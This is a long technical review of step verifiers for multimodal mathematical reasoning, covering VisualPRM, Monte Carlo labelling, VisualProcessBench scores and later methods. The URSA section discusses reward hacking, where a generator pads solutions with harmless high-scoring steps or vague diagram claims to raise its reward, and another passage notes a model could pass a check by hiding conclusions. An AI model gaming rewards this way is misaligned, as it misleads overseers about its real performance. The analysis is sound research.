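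The group checked the test against human judgement on 979 descriptions. Three annotators decided whether each description contained enough information to work out the answer, and the group used the majority decision.

| Blindfolded reasoner | Annotators: sufficient | Annotators: insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the correct answer | 550 | 44 |
| Failed | 90 | 295 |

The test agreed with the annotators in 86.3% of cases. It rejected 14.1% of the descriptions they judged sufficient and accepted 13.0% of those they judged insufficient. Haozhe Wang and colleagues emphasize that it more often rejected a good description (9.2% of all cases) than accepted a bad one (4.5%), but this is mostly because annotators judged almost twice as many descriptions sufficient as insufficient.

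A failure is also less informative than a success. Annotators disagreed with the result 7% of the time when the reasoner succeeded and 23% of the time when it failed, so nearly a quarter of the descriptions that the test would reject were good enough. The proportion could be higher on hard mathematics problems, where the reasoner may fail because it can't do the mathematics.

These results are fairly encouraging for text-only verification. Given a sufficient description, a text-only model solved the problem 86% of the time, so the rest of the solution usually didn't require the image. A text-only verifier might likewise check the reasoning well if it had accurate visual facts. Getting those facts is harder, because annotators found 35% of the descriptions insufficient.

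The test can't replace a visual step verifier. It needs the correct answer, which is available in training but not when choosing among solutions to a new problem. It gives one result for all the visual facts, so it doesn't show which one is wrong. A false statement that doesn't affect the answer will also pass. A model could also pass by putting its conclusions in the visual blocks, which the instructions forbid but the reward doesn't detect.

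Rewarding the visual facts improved perception more than mathematics. Without this reward, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 79.7% on V*, a test of fine visual detail, but rose from 73.8% to 74.4% on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images. Haozhe Wang and colleagues say this is because reasoning benchmarks usually don't require complex perception. The reward may also be less accurate in mathematics if the blindfolded reasoner makes more mistakes there.

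An earlier method, *Vision-SR1* (Zongxia Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), has the same model describe the image and then answer again from its own description. This avoids running a second model but makes failures harder to interpret, because a model that reasons badly may answer wrongly even from a perfect description.

### From image problems back to text

Transfer from images to text has been tested more directly. Weiyun Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained VisualPRM, an 8-billion-parameter step verifier, on solutions to problems with images, then used it to choose among eight solutions to each text-only problem. The table shows the gain over the generator's baseline score, in percentage points. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

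| Generator | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.7 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.1 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 1.0 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 3.5 |

Accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 5.3 points on MATH-500 and 5.4 on GPQA. The gains on GSM8K were small, but most of the generators already scored above 90% there.

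This suggests that much of step checking is the same skill with or without an image. That is not very surprising, because solutions to diagram problems contain a lot of ordinary algebra and arithmetic. Once a solution states that y = 20 cos 60°, evaluating the expression doesn't require the image. VisualPRM was therefore trained on many steps of the kind it later scored in text problems, where all the facts are in the text. A text-only verifier has also been trained on such steps, but it lacks the image when applied to diagram problems, so VisualPRM's success on text problems is weak evidence that a text-only verifier would succeed on diagram problems.

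The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper gives no majority-voting results for the text problems. On image problems, majority voting accounted for 6.0 of the 8.4 points that InternVL2.5-8B gained with VisualPRM. If voting helps as much on text, it would produce most of the gains in the table without a verifier.

The Qwen models' baselines on MATH-500 are 75.5%, 83.1% and 83.1%, but a single run on 500 problems should give a multiple of 0.2. The baselines may be averages over several runs, or they may come from a different set of MATH problems. If they come from a different set, the 6.1-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B is a difference between scores on two different tests. The InternVL2.5 baselines don't have this problem, so their gains of 4.6 to 9.4 points are better evidence. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 5.0 points is only 10 of 198 questions, or about one standard error if the two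 scores are treated as independent. The consistent gains across the six generators are more convincing, though all six answered the same questions.

Even a real gain over voting wouldn't show how much of VisualPRM's skill on text came from the image problems. Its pretrained model had already learned mathematics from text, and training on step labels of any kind might have taught it to use that knowledge for scoring. Weiyun Wang and colleagues also don't compare VisualPRM with a verifier trained on text step labels, so we don't know whether it is nearly as good on text as a specialized verifier or well behind it.

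## How step verifiers for images are trained and tested

The transfer gap for diagram problems is still unknown because no one seems to have published scores for text-only verifiers on them. But many scores have been published for verifiers trained with images, and a text-only verifier would have to match those scores.

### Where VisualPRM's labels come from

Much of the later work builds on VisualPRM or its training data. *VisualPRM400K* (Weiyun Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the conference version of the 2025 paper that introduced VisualPRM, with the same main results. It uses Math-Shepherd's automatic labelling method, with the image added to the input.

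VisualPRM400K contains about 400,000 solutions and 2 million labelled steps. Its images and questions come from an existing collection, MMPR v1.1. InternVL2.5, a family of open vision-language models, generated four solutions to each question, and each solution was divided into at most 12 steps. A model then completed the solution 16 times from every step, so one question can require up to 4 × 12 × 16 = 768 completions, and the whole dataset required roughly 32 million.

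A step counts as correct if at least one of its 16 completions reaches the known answer. In the triangle problem from the previous section, suppose the second step wrongly says that y is opposite the marked angle. Thirteen completions continue from this error and arrive at 17.3. The other three correct the misreading of the diagram, switch to the cosine and get 10, the known answer. The success rate is 3/16, or about 0.19, so the step counts as correct even though it misreads the diagram.

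If each completion has a probability q of recovering from a wrong step, the probability that the step passes is

$$P(\text{labelled correct}) = 1-(1-q)^{16}$$

The wrong step passes 15% of the time when q is 0.01, 56% when q is 0.05 and 96% when q is 3/16. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing alone gives q = 0.25, so the wrong step passes 99% of the time.

The opposite mistake, labeling a correct step "incorrect", is rarer because it happens only if all 16 completions fail. This occurs mainly on problems that the model can hardly solve or whose image it keeps misreading. The labels therefore lean heavily towards "correct", and only about 10% of the steps in VisualPRM400K are labeled incorrect.

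### Training and scoring

VisualPRM is trained on conversations with one turn per solution step. The first turn contains the image, the question and the first step, and the model responds with a plus or minus sign. Each later turn adds a step, and the model responds with another sign. To score a new solution, the model processes all the steps at once, with a plus sign already placed after each one. Each step's score is the probability the model assigns to "+" at that position, so a single pass gives all the step scores without generating any text. The solution's score is the average of its step scores.

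This shortcut also makes the verifier score each step as if it had already marked all the earlier ones correct. *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives VisualPRM's official threshold for a correct step as 0.85. The threshold probably has to be that high because a model trained on 90% positive labels gives most steps a high score.

Weiyun Wang and colleagues compared three ways of turning the success rates into training labels. The table shows the best-of-8 results with InternVL2.5-8B as the generator.

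| Labels | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Macro F1 on VisualProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Did the success rate rise, fall or stay the same? | 37.4 | 55.0 |
| Did any completion succeed? Steps up to the first error only | 40.6 | 61.6 |
| Did any completion succeed? All steps | 41.1 | 62.0 |

Labels based on the change in success rate, which the group call advantage labels, would expose the bad step in the triangle example if 10 of 16 completions succeeded before the misreading and only 3 after it. But 16 completions give a noisy estimate. If the true success rate is 50% both before and after a harmless step, the two counts match only 14% of the time. Otherwise, the step seems to have helped or hurt purely by chance. Value labels, which record only whether any completion succeeded, are less sensitive to this noise.

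Stopping at the first error made only about half a point of difference on each test. The rule for combining step scores mattered more. The average and the minimum clearly beat the maximum, since most solutions have at least one safe opening step with a high score, even if later steps are wrong.

### VisualProcessBench

Weiyun Wang and colleagues also built VisualProcessBench to test verifiers on individual steps. It has 2,866 solutions to problems from five existing benchmarks. Human experts labelled 26,950 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. They marked every error in a solution, while ProcessBench records only the first. Marking every error suits newer models, which may fix a mistake and continue correctly.

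*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the benchmark's composition. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QvQ-72B-Preview each wrote between 825 and 870 of the solutions, and InternVL2.5-78B wrote the other 306. Of the labeled steps, 16,585 are correct, 7,691 are incorrect and 2,674 are neutral. The official score is macro F1 over all steps pooled together, excluding the neutral ones. MathVerse has the most influence on the result because it supplies more than a third of the solutions.

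By these counts, a verifier that marks every step correct would be right 68% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 41. Published tables give random guessing a score of 50, which is what a verifier would get by marking a random 68% of the steps correct. Deciding each step by coin toss would give 48.

VisualPRM scored 62.0, close to Gemini-2.0-Flash (62.3) and a little above GPT-4o (60.3). InternVL2.5-8B, a general model of the same size, scored 48.0, no better than random guessing. It labeled most steps correct, so its F1 was 76.8 on correct steps and only 19.2 on incorrect ones. Training on step labels raised the score far more than a tenfold increase in size did, since InternVL2.5-78B reached only 52.6.

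VisualPRM400K's labels share an untrained judge's bias towards acceptance, which limits their usefulness too. The verifier still did well, perhaps because the few "incorrect" labels are fairly reliable. A step was labelled incorrect only if all 16 completions failed.

### Best-of-8 and the value of voting

Weiyun Wang and colleagues tested best-of-8 on seven benchmarks: the five sources of VisualProcessBench plus MathVista and LogicVista. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

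| Generator | Gain (points) | VisualPRM's pick from eight | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 8.9 | 45.8 | 36.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 8.4 | 41.2 | 32.8 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6-8B | 8.0 | 37.5 | 29.5 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 6.3 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 5.9 | 51.9 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.7 | 45.1 | 41.4 |

VisualPRM helped all six generators, including the two from other model families. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained the least. This can't be fully explained by its solutions being unfamiliar to VisualPRM, because MiniCPM gained 8.0 points and its solutions were also unfamiliar.

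Majority voting alone gave InternVL2.5-8B most of its gain, and VisualPRM scored only 2.4 points higher. VisualPRM also beat an outcome verifier, and with 128 candidates it led both methods by 3.1 to 4.3 points.

*Athena* (Shuai Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a second comparison, using its own outcome and step verifiers. The table shows averages calculated from the individual results on the same seven benchmarks.

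| Generator | Single answer | Majority vote of eight | Outcome verifier | Athena step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.6 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.1 | 56.3 | 57.1 | 59.5 |

Voting accounts for about half of the step verifier's gain. The outcome verifier improves on voting by around 1 point, and the step verifier by around 3. The step verifier's margin is close to the 2.4 points for VisualPRM, so a trained step verifier seems to be worth 2 to 3 points more than voting with eight candidates.

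Shuai Wang and colleagues also list VisualPRM's results. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VisualPRM falls below majority voting on four of the seven benchmarks, but the comparison is unfair because they copied its scores from the original paper, where it chose from different candidate answers. With InternVL2.5-8B, the mismatch favours VisualPRM, which scores 35.8% on MathVerse, compared with 26.1% for Athena and 24.7% for majority voting. This difference probably has more to do with the test set-up than with the verifiers.

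The same tables include the voting results on text problems that are missing from the VisualPRM paper. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.1 points with VisualPRM and would have gained 4.4 with voting. With the 72-billion-parameter generator, voting scored higher than VisualPRM, 86.0% to 85.2%. The candidates may again differ, but most of VisualPRM's benefit on text could have come without a verifier.

General models that haven't been trained as verifiers often pick answers less accurately than majority voting does. Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) tested three open generators on MathVista in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*. Majority voting beat best-of-N selection with all three, by 4.3 to 7.1 points. On MMMU, with Gemini 2 as the judge, selection beat voting by at most 1.9 points for two generators and trailed it by 3.4 for the third. The MathVista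 scores are consistent with a sample of only 211 problems, which would give each score a standard error of about 3 points.

When several candidates give the same answer, the method averages their scores, which may also lead it to select worse answers. An answer that appears once with a score of 1.0 beats an answer that appears six times with an average of 0.9, even though six agreeing solutions are good evidence. Adding up the scores for each answer would account for both the number of votes and the judge's scores.

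### Soft labels and tree search

*MM-PRM* (2025) uses soft labels, so a step from which 3 of 16 completions succeed gets a target of 0.19 instead of the hard label of 1. The soft label reflects that most completions failed, but it depends on both the quality of the step and the difficulty of the problem, since a sound step in a hard problem may also have a low success rate.

The MM-PRM team started from 10,000 school-level problems with images and produced about 747,000 step labels. They used the tree search from OmegaPRM, a labelling method for text problems. The search looks for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. In a 12-step solution, it first generates several completions from step 6. If some reach the correct answer, the first error probably comes later, so the search moves to step 9. If none do, it moves to step 3. About four tests locate the error, while Math-Shepherd's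 method would test all 12 steps. The tree also stores the completions so the search can explore new branches from them.

The verifier chose among 16 candidates on five benchmarks. The average gain was 8.7 points for InternVL2.5-8B, 7.2 for the 26B version, 5.2 for 38B and 4.0 for 78B. There are no majority-voting results to compare with, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the verifier itself. One of the largest gains was on OlympiadBench, where InternVL2.5-8B rose from 5.2% to 15.3%. The OlympiadBench scores with the verifier are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test of only 150 problems, so this gain would be about 15 problems.

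MM-PRM also trained a verifier on hard labels, using VisualPRM's rule that a step is correct if any continuation from it succeeds. On 500 test problems, averaging the step scores gave 43.0% accuracy with soft labels and 34.4% with hard labels. The generator alone scored 33.9%, so the hard-label verifier barely helped when scores were averaged. Using the minimum step score instead nearly closed the gap, with 37.4% for soft labels and 36.8% for hard labels.

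Hard labels did surprisingly badly here, given that VisualPRM works well with them. The number of completions may be the reason. A hard label passes a step if any completion succeeds, so extra completions make it more lenient, although they improve a soft label. If each completion has a 5% chance of recovering from a wrong step, the step passes 56% of the time after 16 completions and 92% after 50. The tree search allows up to 1,000 completions per problem, and some steps probably receive many more than 16.

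Soft labels also change which ways of combining step scores into a solution score work. In *MM-PRM*, the maximum step score did as well as the average (43.4% against 43.0%), although it was clearly worse for VisualPRM. With soft labels, the first step's score estimates how likely the generator is to solve the problem, so it is no longer close to 1 in almost every solution. The highest score then tends to come from a later step that has brought the solution near a right answer.

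### Fewer and cleaner labels

Athena discards doubtful labels. Shuai Wang and colleagues have a weak model and a strong model complete each solution, and keep a step only if both give it the same label. The strong model may recover from a wrong step, and the weak model may fail after a correct one, so agreement suggests that the label reflects the step rather than the model completing it.

When checked against human labels on 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong completer's were 83.4% accurate. Where the two agreed, accuracy was 94.1%. If the completers made independent mistakes, they would agree on about 69% of the steps, with 94.7% accuracy, which is close to the measured figure.

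That may not hold for images. The check used text problems and completers from two different developers, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. For the training data, the group used two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, which may well misread the same diagrams. If both mistake an adjacent side for the opposite side, both will fail to reach the right answer after a correct step and agree on the wrong label.

The ablations show how much each part of the method contributed. All the verifiers chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

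| Training | MathVista (%) | WeMath (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 71.6 | 44.7 |
| Outcome labels on 600,000 solutions | 72.8 | 45.1 |
| 5,000 random samples with step labels | 73.1 | 45.2 |
| 5,000 filtered samples | 74.1 | 45.8 |
| Filtered samples, starting from the outcome verifier | 74.8 | 46.2 |
| The same, with extra copies of data containing errors | 75.2 | 46.4 |
| 300,000 unfiltered samples, with both additions | 75.5 | 46.4 |

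With filtering, 5,000 samples did about as well as 300,000. Creating the data took 1/45 of the computing time, and training the verifier took 1/60. The full saving is smaller because the best version starts from an outcome verifier trained on 600,000 solutions, though outcome labels are easy to produce. 5,000 random samples came within about 2.5 points of the largest dataset, and filtering added 1.0 point on MathVista and 0.6 on WeMath.

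Athena scored 65.9 on VisualProcessBench, 3.9 points above VisualPRM. The improvement came entirely from MMMU, DynaMath and WeMath, where Athena beat VisualPRM by 10 to 16 points. It scored slightly below VisualPRM on MathVision and MathVerse, which together supply 61% of the solutions.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler filter, which keeps solutions that contain both correct and incorrect steps and avoids unreliable labels. A tenth of the training data, selected this way, matched the full dataset. This is encouraging for other settings where labels are expensive, including languages with no step labels, provided that a small set can be labelled accurately.

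### Reweighting the training data

Training sets for visual verifiers combine geometry, charts, science questions and other kinds of problem, and the labels may be much better for some than for others. DreamPRM learns how much each group, or domain, should count. As Cao, Wang and colleagues, in *DreamPRM*, describe it, training has two levels. With weight w_k and loss L_k for domain k, the lower level fits the verifier's parameters θ, and the upper level adjusts the weights to do well on a separate set of problems:

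$$\min_{w}\; L_{\text{meta}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_k w_k L_k(\theta)$$

If the geometry labels are noisy, giving them more weight will hurt the verifier on the separate set, so the upper level reduces their weight. Unlike Athena's filter, this method can't separate good labels from bad ones within a domain. The separate set also has to resemble the problems the verifier will later be used on. Cao and colleagues report that their method beat other data selection methods on both mathematics and general benchmarks.

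A later comparison suggests that the benefit for error detection is small. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) trained several kinds of verifier on the same version of VisualPRM400K and tested them on VisualProcessBench. Its own method, BayesianPRM, scored 62.2, followed by BetaPRM at 60.8. Ordinary training scored 59.8. DreamPRM scored below BetaPRM, so it beat ordinary training by at most about 1 point.

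The paper calls its overall score micro-F1, which under the usual definition equals accuracy when there are two classes. By that measure, a verifier that marked every step correct would get 68%, higher than all the verifiers compared. The score is therefore probably the benchmark's pooled macro F1. Either way, the paper's comparison of verifiers is informative because they had the same training data.

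### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

VisualPRM judges each step without first writing an analysis. VRPRM, by Chen and colleagues, writes a short analysis of the whole solution and then gives each step a 0 or a 1. It builds on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer model already trained to reason at length.

The verifier's labels come from VisualPRM400K, but with stricter rules. A step counts as incorrect if its success rate is 0.125 or lower, and as correct if the rate is at least 0.75. A step with 3 successes in 16 falls between the two, so the verifier gets no training signal from it. For the written analyses, a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, judged every step with access to the reference answer. Chen and colleagues kept an analysis only if Kimi's judgements matched every clear label.

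Kimi's analyses passed this test for 83% of the solutions with only correct steps but only 47% of those with at least one incorrect step, even with up to three attempts. Some failures were formatting errors, but the gap between the two groups suggests that the analyses often contradicted the labels for incorrect steps. Many of the clearest labels in VisualPRM400K may be wrong, or Kimi may have failed to detect the errors.

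The model first learned to imitate 1,378 examples containing about 5,500 clear step labels. It then trained with reinforcement learning on 40,000 more solutions, with a reward based mainly on the macro F1 of its step judgements within each solution. The table shows macro F1 on VisualProcessBench.

| Version | With written analysis | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Before verifier training | 42.5 | – |
| After imitation | 66.8 | 61.6 |
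| After reinforcement learning | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The first stage produced most of the improvement. Before training, the model scored 42.5, close to the 41 it would have scored by marking every step correct. A few thousand labels were enough to widen that gap, so the backbone evidently already had much of the ability needed to check a solution.

Written analysis added 5.1 points after imitation and 3.7 after reinforcement learning. Part of this gain may come from the scoring format, because the version without analysis judged all steps at once instead of one at a time. VRPRM was also slower with analysis, taking 2.1 seconds per solution, compared with 0.6 for the version without it and 0.4 for VisualPRM.

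Reinforcement learning added 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues argue that it contributed more than this, because more imitation training on the same pool of solutions lowered the score to 61.2. But that extra training used examples without written analyses, and 61.2 is almost the same as the imitation model's score without analysis. The extra training may have taught the model to stop using its analysis.

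In best-of-8, the reported gains are far larger than for any other visual verifier. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, in percent.

| Generator | Single answer | VisualPRM | VRPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.9 | 43.0 | 58.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 40.6 | 47.0 | 64.0 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 |

On LogicVista, VRPRM raised the smallest generator's score from 35.1% to 72.9%, while VisualPRM raised it to 41.2%. A 7-point lead in macro F1 would not normally produce so large a difference. VRPRM might be solving the problems itself and then picking a candidate with the same answer, which would work well if its backbone is much stronger than the generators. But its outputs average only about 240 tokens, which leaves little room to solve a hard problem.

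The prompt included the reference answer throughout training, and a verifier that still had it at test time would easily find the correct candidates. Chen and colleagues state that they never give VRPRM the answer during testing. Testing the untrained backbone on the same problems, and also taking a majority vote over its answers, would show how much of the gain comes from checking steps.

GM-PRM scores and analyzes each step. When it finds an error, it corrects the first wrong step, and the generator can continue from there. Correcting a step can create a new candidate, so accuracy is no longer limited by pass@N. In the triangle problem, changing "opposite" to "adjacent" would probably be enough. However, a verifier that misreads the diagram could insert its own mistake into a correct solution.

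### Step scores as rewards

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes URSA, a three-stage method that uses a visual step verifier to train a generator. The first stage trains an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on a million worked solutions. The second trains a verifier on 1.1 million automatically generated labels, which cover both the logic of a step and its consistency with the image. The third uses the verifier to help train the generator further by reinforcement learning.

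The third stage is open to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without getting better at the task. If the reward is the average step score, the earlier example with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 would get 0.75 despite its doubtful third step. If the model adds four harmless steps that restate the question and score 0.98 each, the average rises to 0.865. The error is still there, but the solution now scores higher than a correct one whose steps all score 0.85. Best-of-N has the same weakness in principle, but the generator isn't trained on the scores, so it doesn't learn to exploit it.

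Luo and colleagues note that reward hacking already affected step rewards for text and might extend to images. Images could make it worse, because a model may learn to make vague statements about a diagram instead of specific ones that the verifier can reject. Luo and colleagues also describe a bias related to solution length. Their remedy, process-as-outcome modelling, uses the step scores to judge the whole solution, so the generator doesn't receive a separate reward for each step.

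PS-GRPO builds this into GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several solutions to a problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. It did better than ordinary GRPO. The final model also beat GPT-4o by an average of 2.7% over six benchmarks, but that result reflects all three stages, including the million worked solutions, not just the step rewards.

### VisualProcessBench scores in 2026

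Chen and colleagues compare the largest set of recent judges. The table gives a selection of their overall scores.

| Judge | Type | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VRPRM | Step verifier | 69.2 |
| EVPV-PRM | Step verifier | 67.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | General model | 67.1 |
| Athena | Step verifier | 65.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | General model | 62.8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | General model | 62.3 |
| VisualPRM | Step verifier | 62.2 |
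| GPT-4o | General model | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General model | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General model | 57.2 |

*Grounding the Score* (2026) presents EVPV-PRM, which checks the visual claims behind each step. The best small verifiers now score about 7 points above VisualPRM and slightly above Gemini-2.5-Pro, a far larger general model from 2025. The comparison leaves out the strongest general models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. Open general models have improved much less at this task, and even the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores below GPT-4o.

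Small differences in the table mean little. Sampling error would be about 0.3 points if the steps were independent, but errors tend to cluster within solutions, so it could be as high as 0.9. Differences in prompts matter more for general models. GPT-4o-mini scores 53.6 in this comparison and 57.9 in the Athena paper, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 57.2 and 60.5. VisualPRM is more stable, with 62.0 originally and 62.2 in the rerun by Chen and colleagues. In their results for individual benchmarks, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash appear to be in the wrong columns, so those results should be read with care.

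All the judges still score well below 100, even on solutions written by models from 2024. It's hard to tell from these scores what the judges get wrong, because the annotators recorded whether a step was correct but didn't distinguish perception errors from reasoning errors. A verifier could gain several points by getting better at algebra while remaining just as likely to accept a misread diagram.

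## Checking whether a step reads the image correctly

In November 2026, Gui and colleagues published a test that separately measures how well a visual step verifier checks calculations and how well it checks statements about the image. For each of 100 questions from VisualProcessBench, they wrote a step describing a relation in the image and a later step doing a calculation. They made a wrong version of each step by changing a single phrase or numerical result. VisualPRM scored the correct version higher in 95 of the 100 calculation pairs but only 64 of the 100 relation pairs.

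The triangle problem from earlier sections is one of the 100. When the group changed the result of 20 cos 60° from 10 to 11, VisualPRM's score for the step fell from 0.818 to 0.037. When they changed "adjacent" to "opposite" in the step that describes side y, the score for that step rose from 0.924 to 0.963.

Guessing would get about 50 relation pairs right. VisualPRM's score of 64 is 2.8 standard errors above that, so it probably gets some information from the image, but not much. A text-only verifier could do as well on the calculation pairs.

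*Grounding the Score* reports that misinterpreting the image was the most common error among the wrong steps in VisualProcessBench, ahead of faulty logic and miscalculation. Gemini-2.5-Pro sorted the steps by error type, and human annotators corrected part of the results.

### Why Monte Carlo labels let misreadings through

In the labels that Weiyun Wang and colleagues used to train VisualPRM, a misread step counts as correct if even one completion recovers from it, as in the triangle example in the previous section. A misreading can also pass without being corrected if it doesn't affect the answer. Gui and colleagues give an example in which one step reverses the direction of an arrow and later steps bypass the mistake.

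A wrong calculation is less likely to be labeled correct. If a solution's last step gives 20 cos 60° as 11 instead of 10, most completions will report 11. The training labels are so probably more accurate for calculations than for relations, which would explain much of the 31-point difference in the paired test.

### Separate labels for perception steps

In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) replaced these labels with a judge model's verdicts. For their dataset, VL-PRM300K, GPT-4.1 wrote solutions in two parts, first describing the image step by step and then reasoning from the description. Another model, o4-mini, judged the steps in order and stopped at the first error. They also computed Monte Carlo scores and dropped the solutions that o4-mini accepted but the scores did not support. This left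 about 290,000 solutions containing 1.32 million steps, and 17% of the steps were incorrect.

Perception errors made up 86% of the incorrect steps. This figure mostly reflects RAVEN, a set of abstract pattern puzzles that supplied 88% of the incorrect steps. In the other five sources, which include charts, science diagrams and simple arithmetic, perception errors still account for 83%. Stopping at the first error also inflates the share, because the description comes before the reasoning and a solution with both kinds of error counts only as a perception error.

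The judge may also have been too strict. It found an error in 97% of GPT-4.1's RAVEN solutions, and Ong and colleagues don't report comparing its labels with human ones. On samples with errors, its labels agreed with the Monte Carlo labels only about 20% of the time. Verifiers trained on the judge's labels still chose better solutions than verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, at all three thresholds the group used for the Monte Carlo labels.

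The group built PerceptionProcessBench to test perception directly. It is built from PuzzleVQA, another set of pattern puzzles, which includes correct image descriptions. GPT-4.1 changed one small detail in each of 1,000 descriptions, so the benchmark has 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect perception steps. The table shows F1 for models of two sizes.

| Model | Before verifier training | Trained without perception errors | Trained with perception errors |
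|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.8 | 33.3 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3 | 33.3 | 70.3 |

A verifier that calls every step correct gets exactly 33.3 on a balanced set. Its precision on correct steps is 0.5 and its recall is 1, while its F1 on incorrect steps is 0:

$$\text{macro F1}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\times0.5\times1}{0.5+1}+0\right)=0.333$$

Verifiers that had seen no perception errors in training therefore accepted every description. They may still have given false descriptions slightly lower scores than true ones, but above the threshold. Ranking pairs, as Gui and colleagues did, would reveal this. Random guessing would score 50 on this test, so 66.8 is a real but limited improvement, and it was measured on puzzles much like those in the training data.

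Perception labels also improved best-of-N results. Leaving them out lowered the average score over four benchmarks by 2.3 to 3.1 points with the two smaller generators and by 0.5 to 1.6 points with the two larger ones. It also removed most of the incorrect steps from the training data, but this is probably not the main reason for the drop, since a balanced version of the dataset with less than half as many solutions worked about as well as the full one.

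### Scoring whole solutions instead of averaging steps

Ong and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among complete solutions. One averages the verifier's step scores. The other treats the whole solution as a single step and uses the probability of a plus sign at the end as the score. The table shows average percent accuracy on four benchmarks with verifiers of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The whole-solution results are for verifiers trained on the full dataset.

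| Generator | Majority vote | 3B, step average | 3B, whole solution | 7B, step average | 7B, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.5 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 53.2 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 55.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 59.7 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 57.5 | 59.2 |

Scoring the whole solution beat averaging the step scores in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. Perception errors are a plausible explanation, because a misread diagram often produces one bad step followed by several that are valid given the mistake, and the average hides the bad one. Using the minimum step score would also avoid this problem, but the group didn't test it. Even with whole-solution scoring, the verifiers clearly beat majority voting only with Gemma3-12B.

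Ong and colleagues also ran VisualPRM with four generators from the Qwen and Gemma families and reported that it lowered accuracy on MathVista by 1 to 2 points. This holds mainly when VisualPRM scores whole solutions, which it wasn't designed to do. Accuracy then fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points. When VisualPRM averaged step scores, as it usually does, the change ranged from −1.1 to +0.3 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5 points for 1,000 problems. VisualPRM therefore didn't clearly lower accuracy, but it didn't raise it either, although it had added 4 points for InternVL2.5-8B in its original tests. Ong and colleagues' own verifiers did better than taking a single answer, but with Qwen2.5-VL-7B they reached at most 71.2% on MathVista, compared with 73.2% for majority voting.

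### Labels checked by a program

A judge model can misread an image just as a generator can. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem with RelProcess, a pipeline that first creates a description of a scene, listing every object, its position and its connections, and then draws the image from it. A program can therefore check a statement such as "E is to the left of R" against the description instead of the image.

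The tasks cover 16 kinds of relation in four groups: spatial position, comparison, ordering, and paths in graphs. The program labels each step separately, so if an early step misreads the scene and the next draws a valid conclusion from that misreading, it labels only the early step "incorrect". The training set has 432,000 solutions and 1.67 million step labels.

Most scenes come in several versions. One edit changes something relevant, such as the position of R, and another changes an irrelevant object. The program rechecks each statement on each image. Moving R may make "E is to the left of R" false while an earlier step, "C points to D", remains true. The pipeline also produces rewordings with the same meaning, and evidence views, which hide distracting objects but keep everything needed to judge the step.

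### How RelPRM learns from the edited images

RelPRM starts from VisualPRM and trains on these solutions together with 144,000 from VisualPRM400K. Its basic loss is the binary cross-entropy used for other step verifiers. Four added terms depend on the score p or its logit, z = log(p/(1 − p)).

The first term uses the evidence views. The model scores the same step twice, once with the full image (p_S) and once with the distractors hidden (p_T). If the second score is closer to the verified label and on the correct side of 0.5, training moves the first score towards it:

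$$L_{\text{distill}} = w\,D_{\text{KL}}(P_T\,\|\,P_S)$$

Here P_T and P_S are the pairs of probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", D_KL measures how far apart they are, and w is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a true statement's probability of "correct" is 0.6 with the full image and 0.9 with the distractors hidden, the loss is about 0.23. The condition matters because the model still misjudged 13% of steps in a test with the distractors hidden, and copying those mistakes would do harm.

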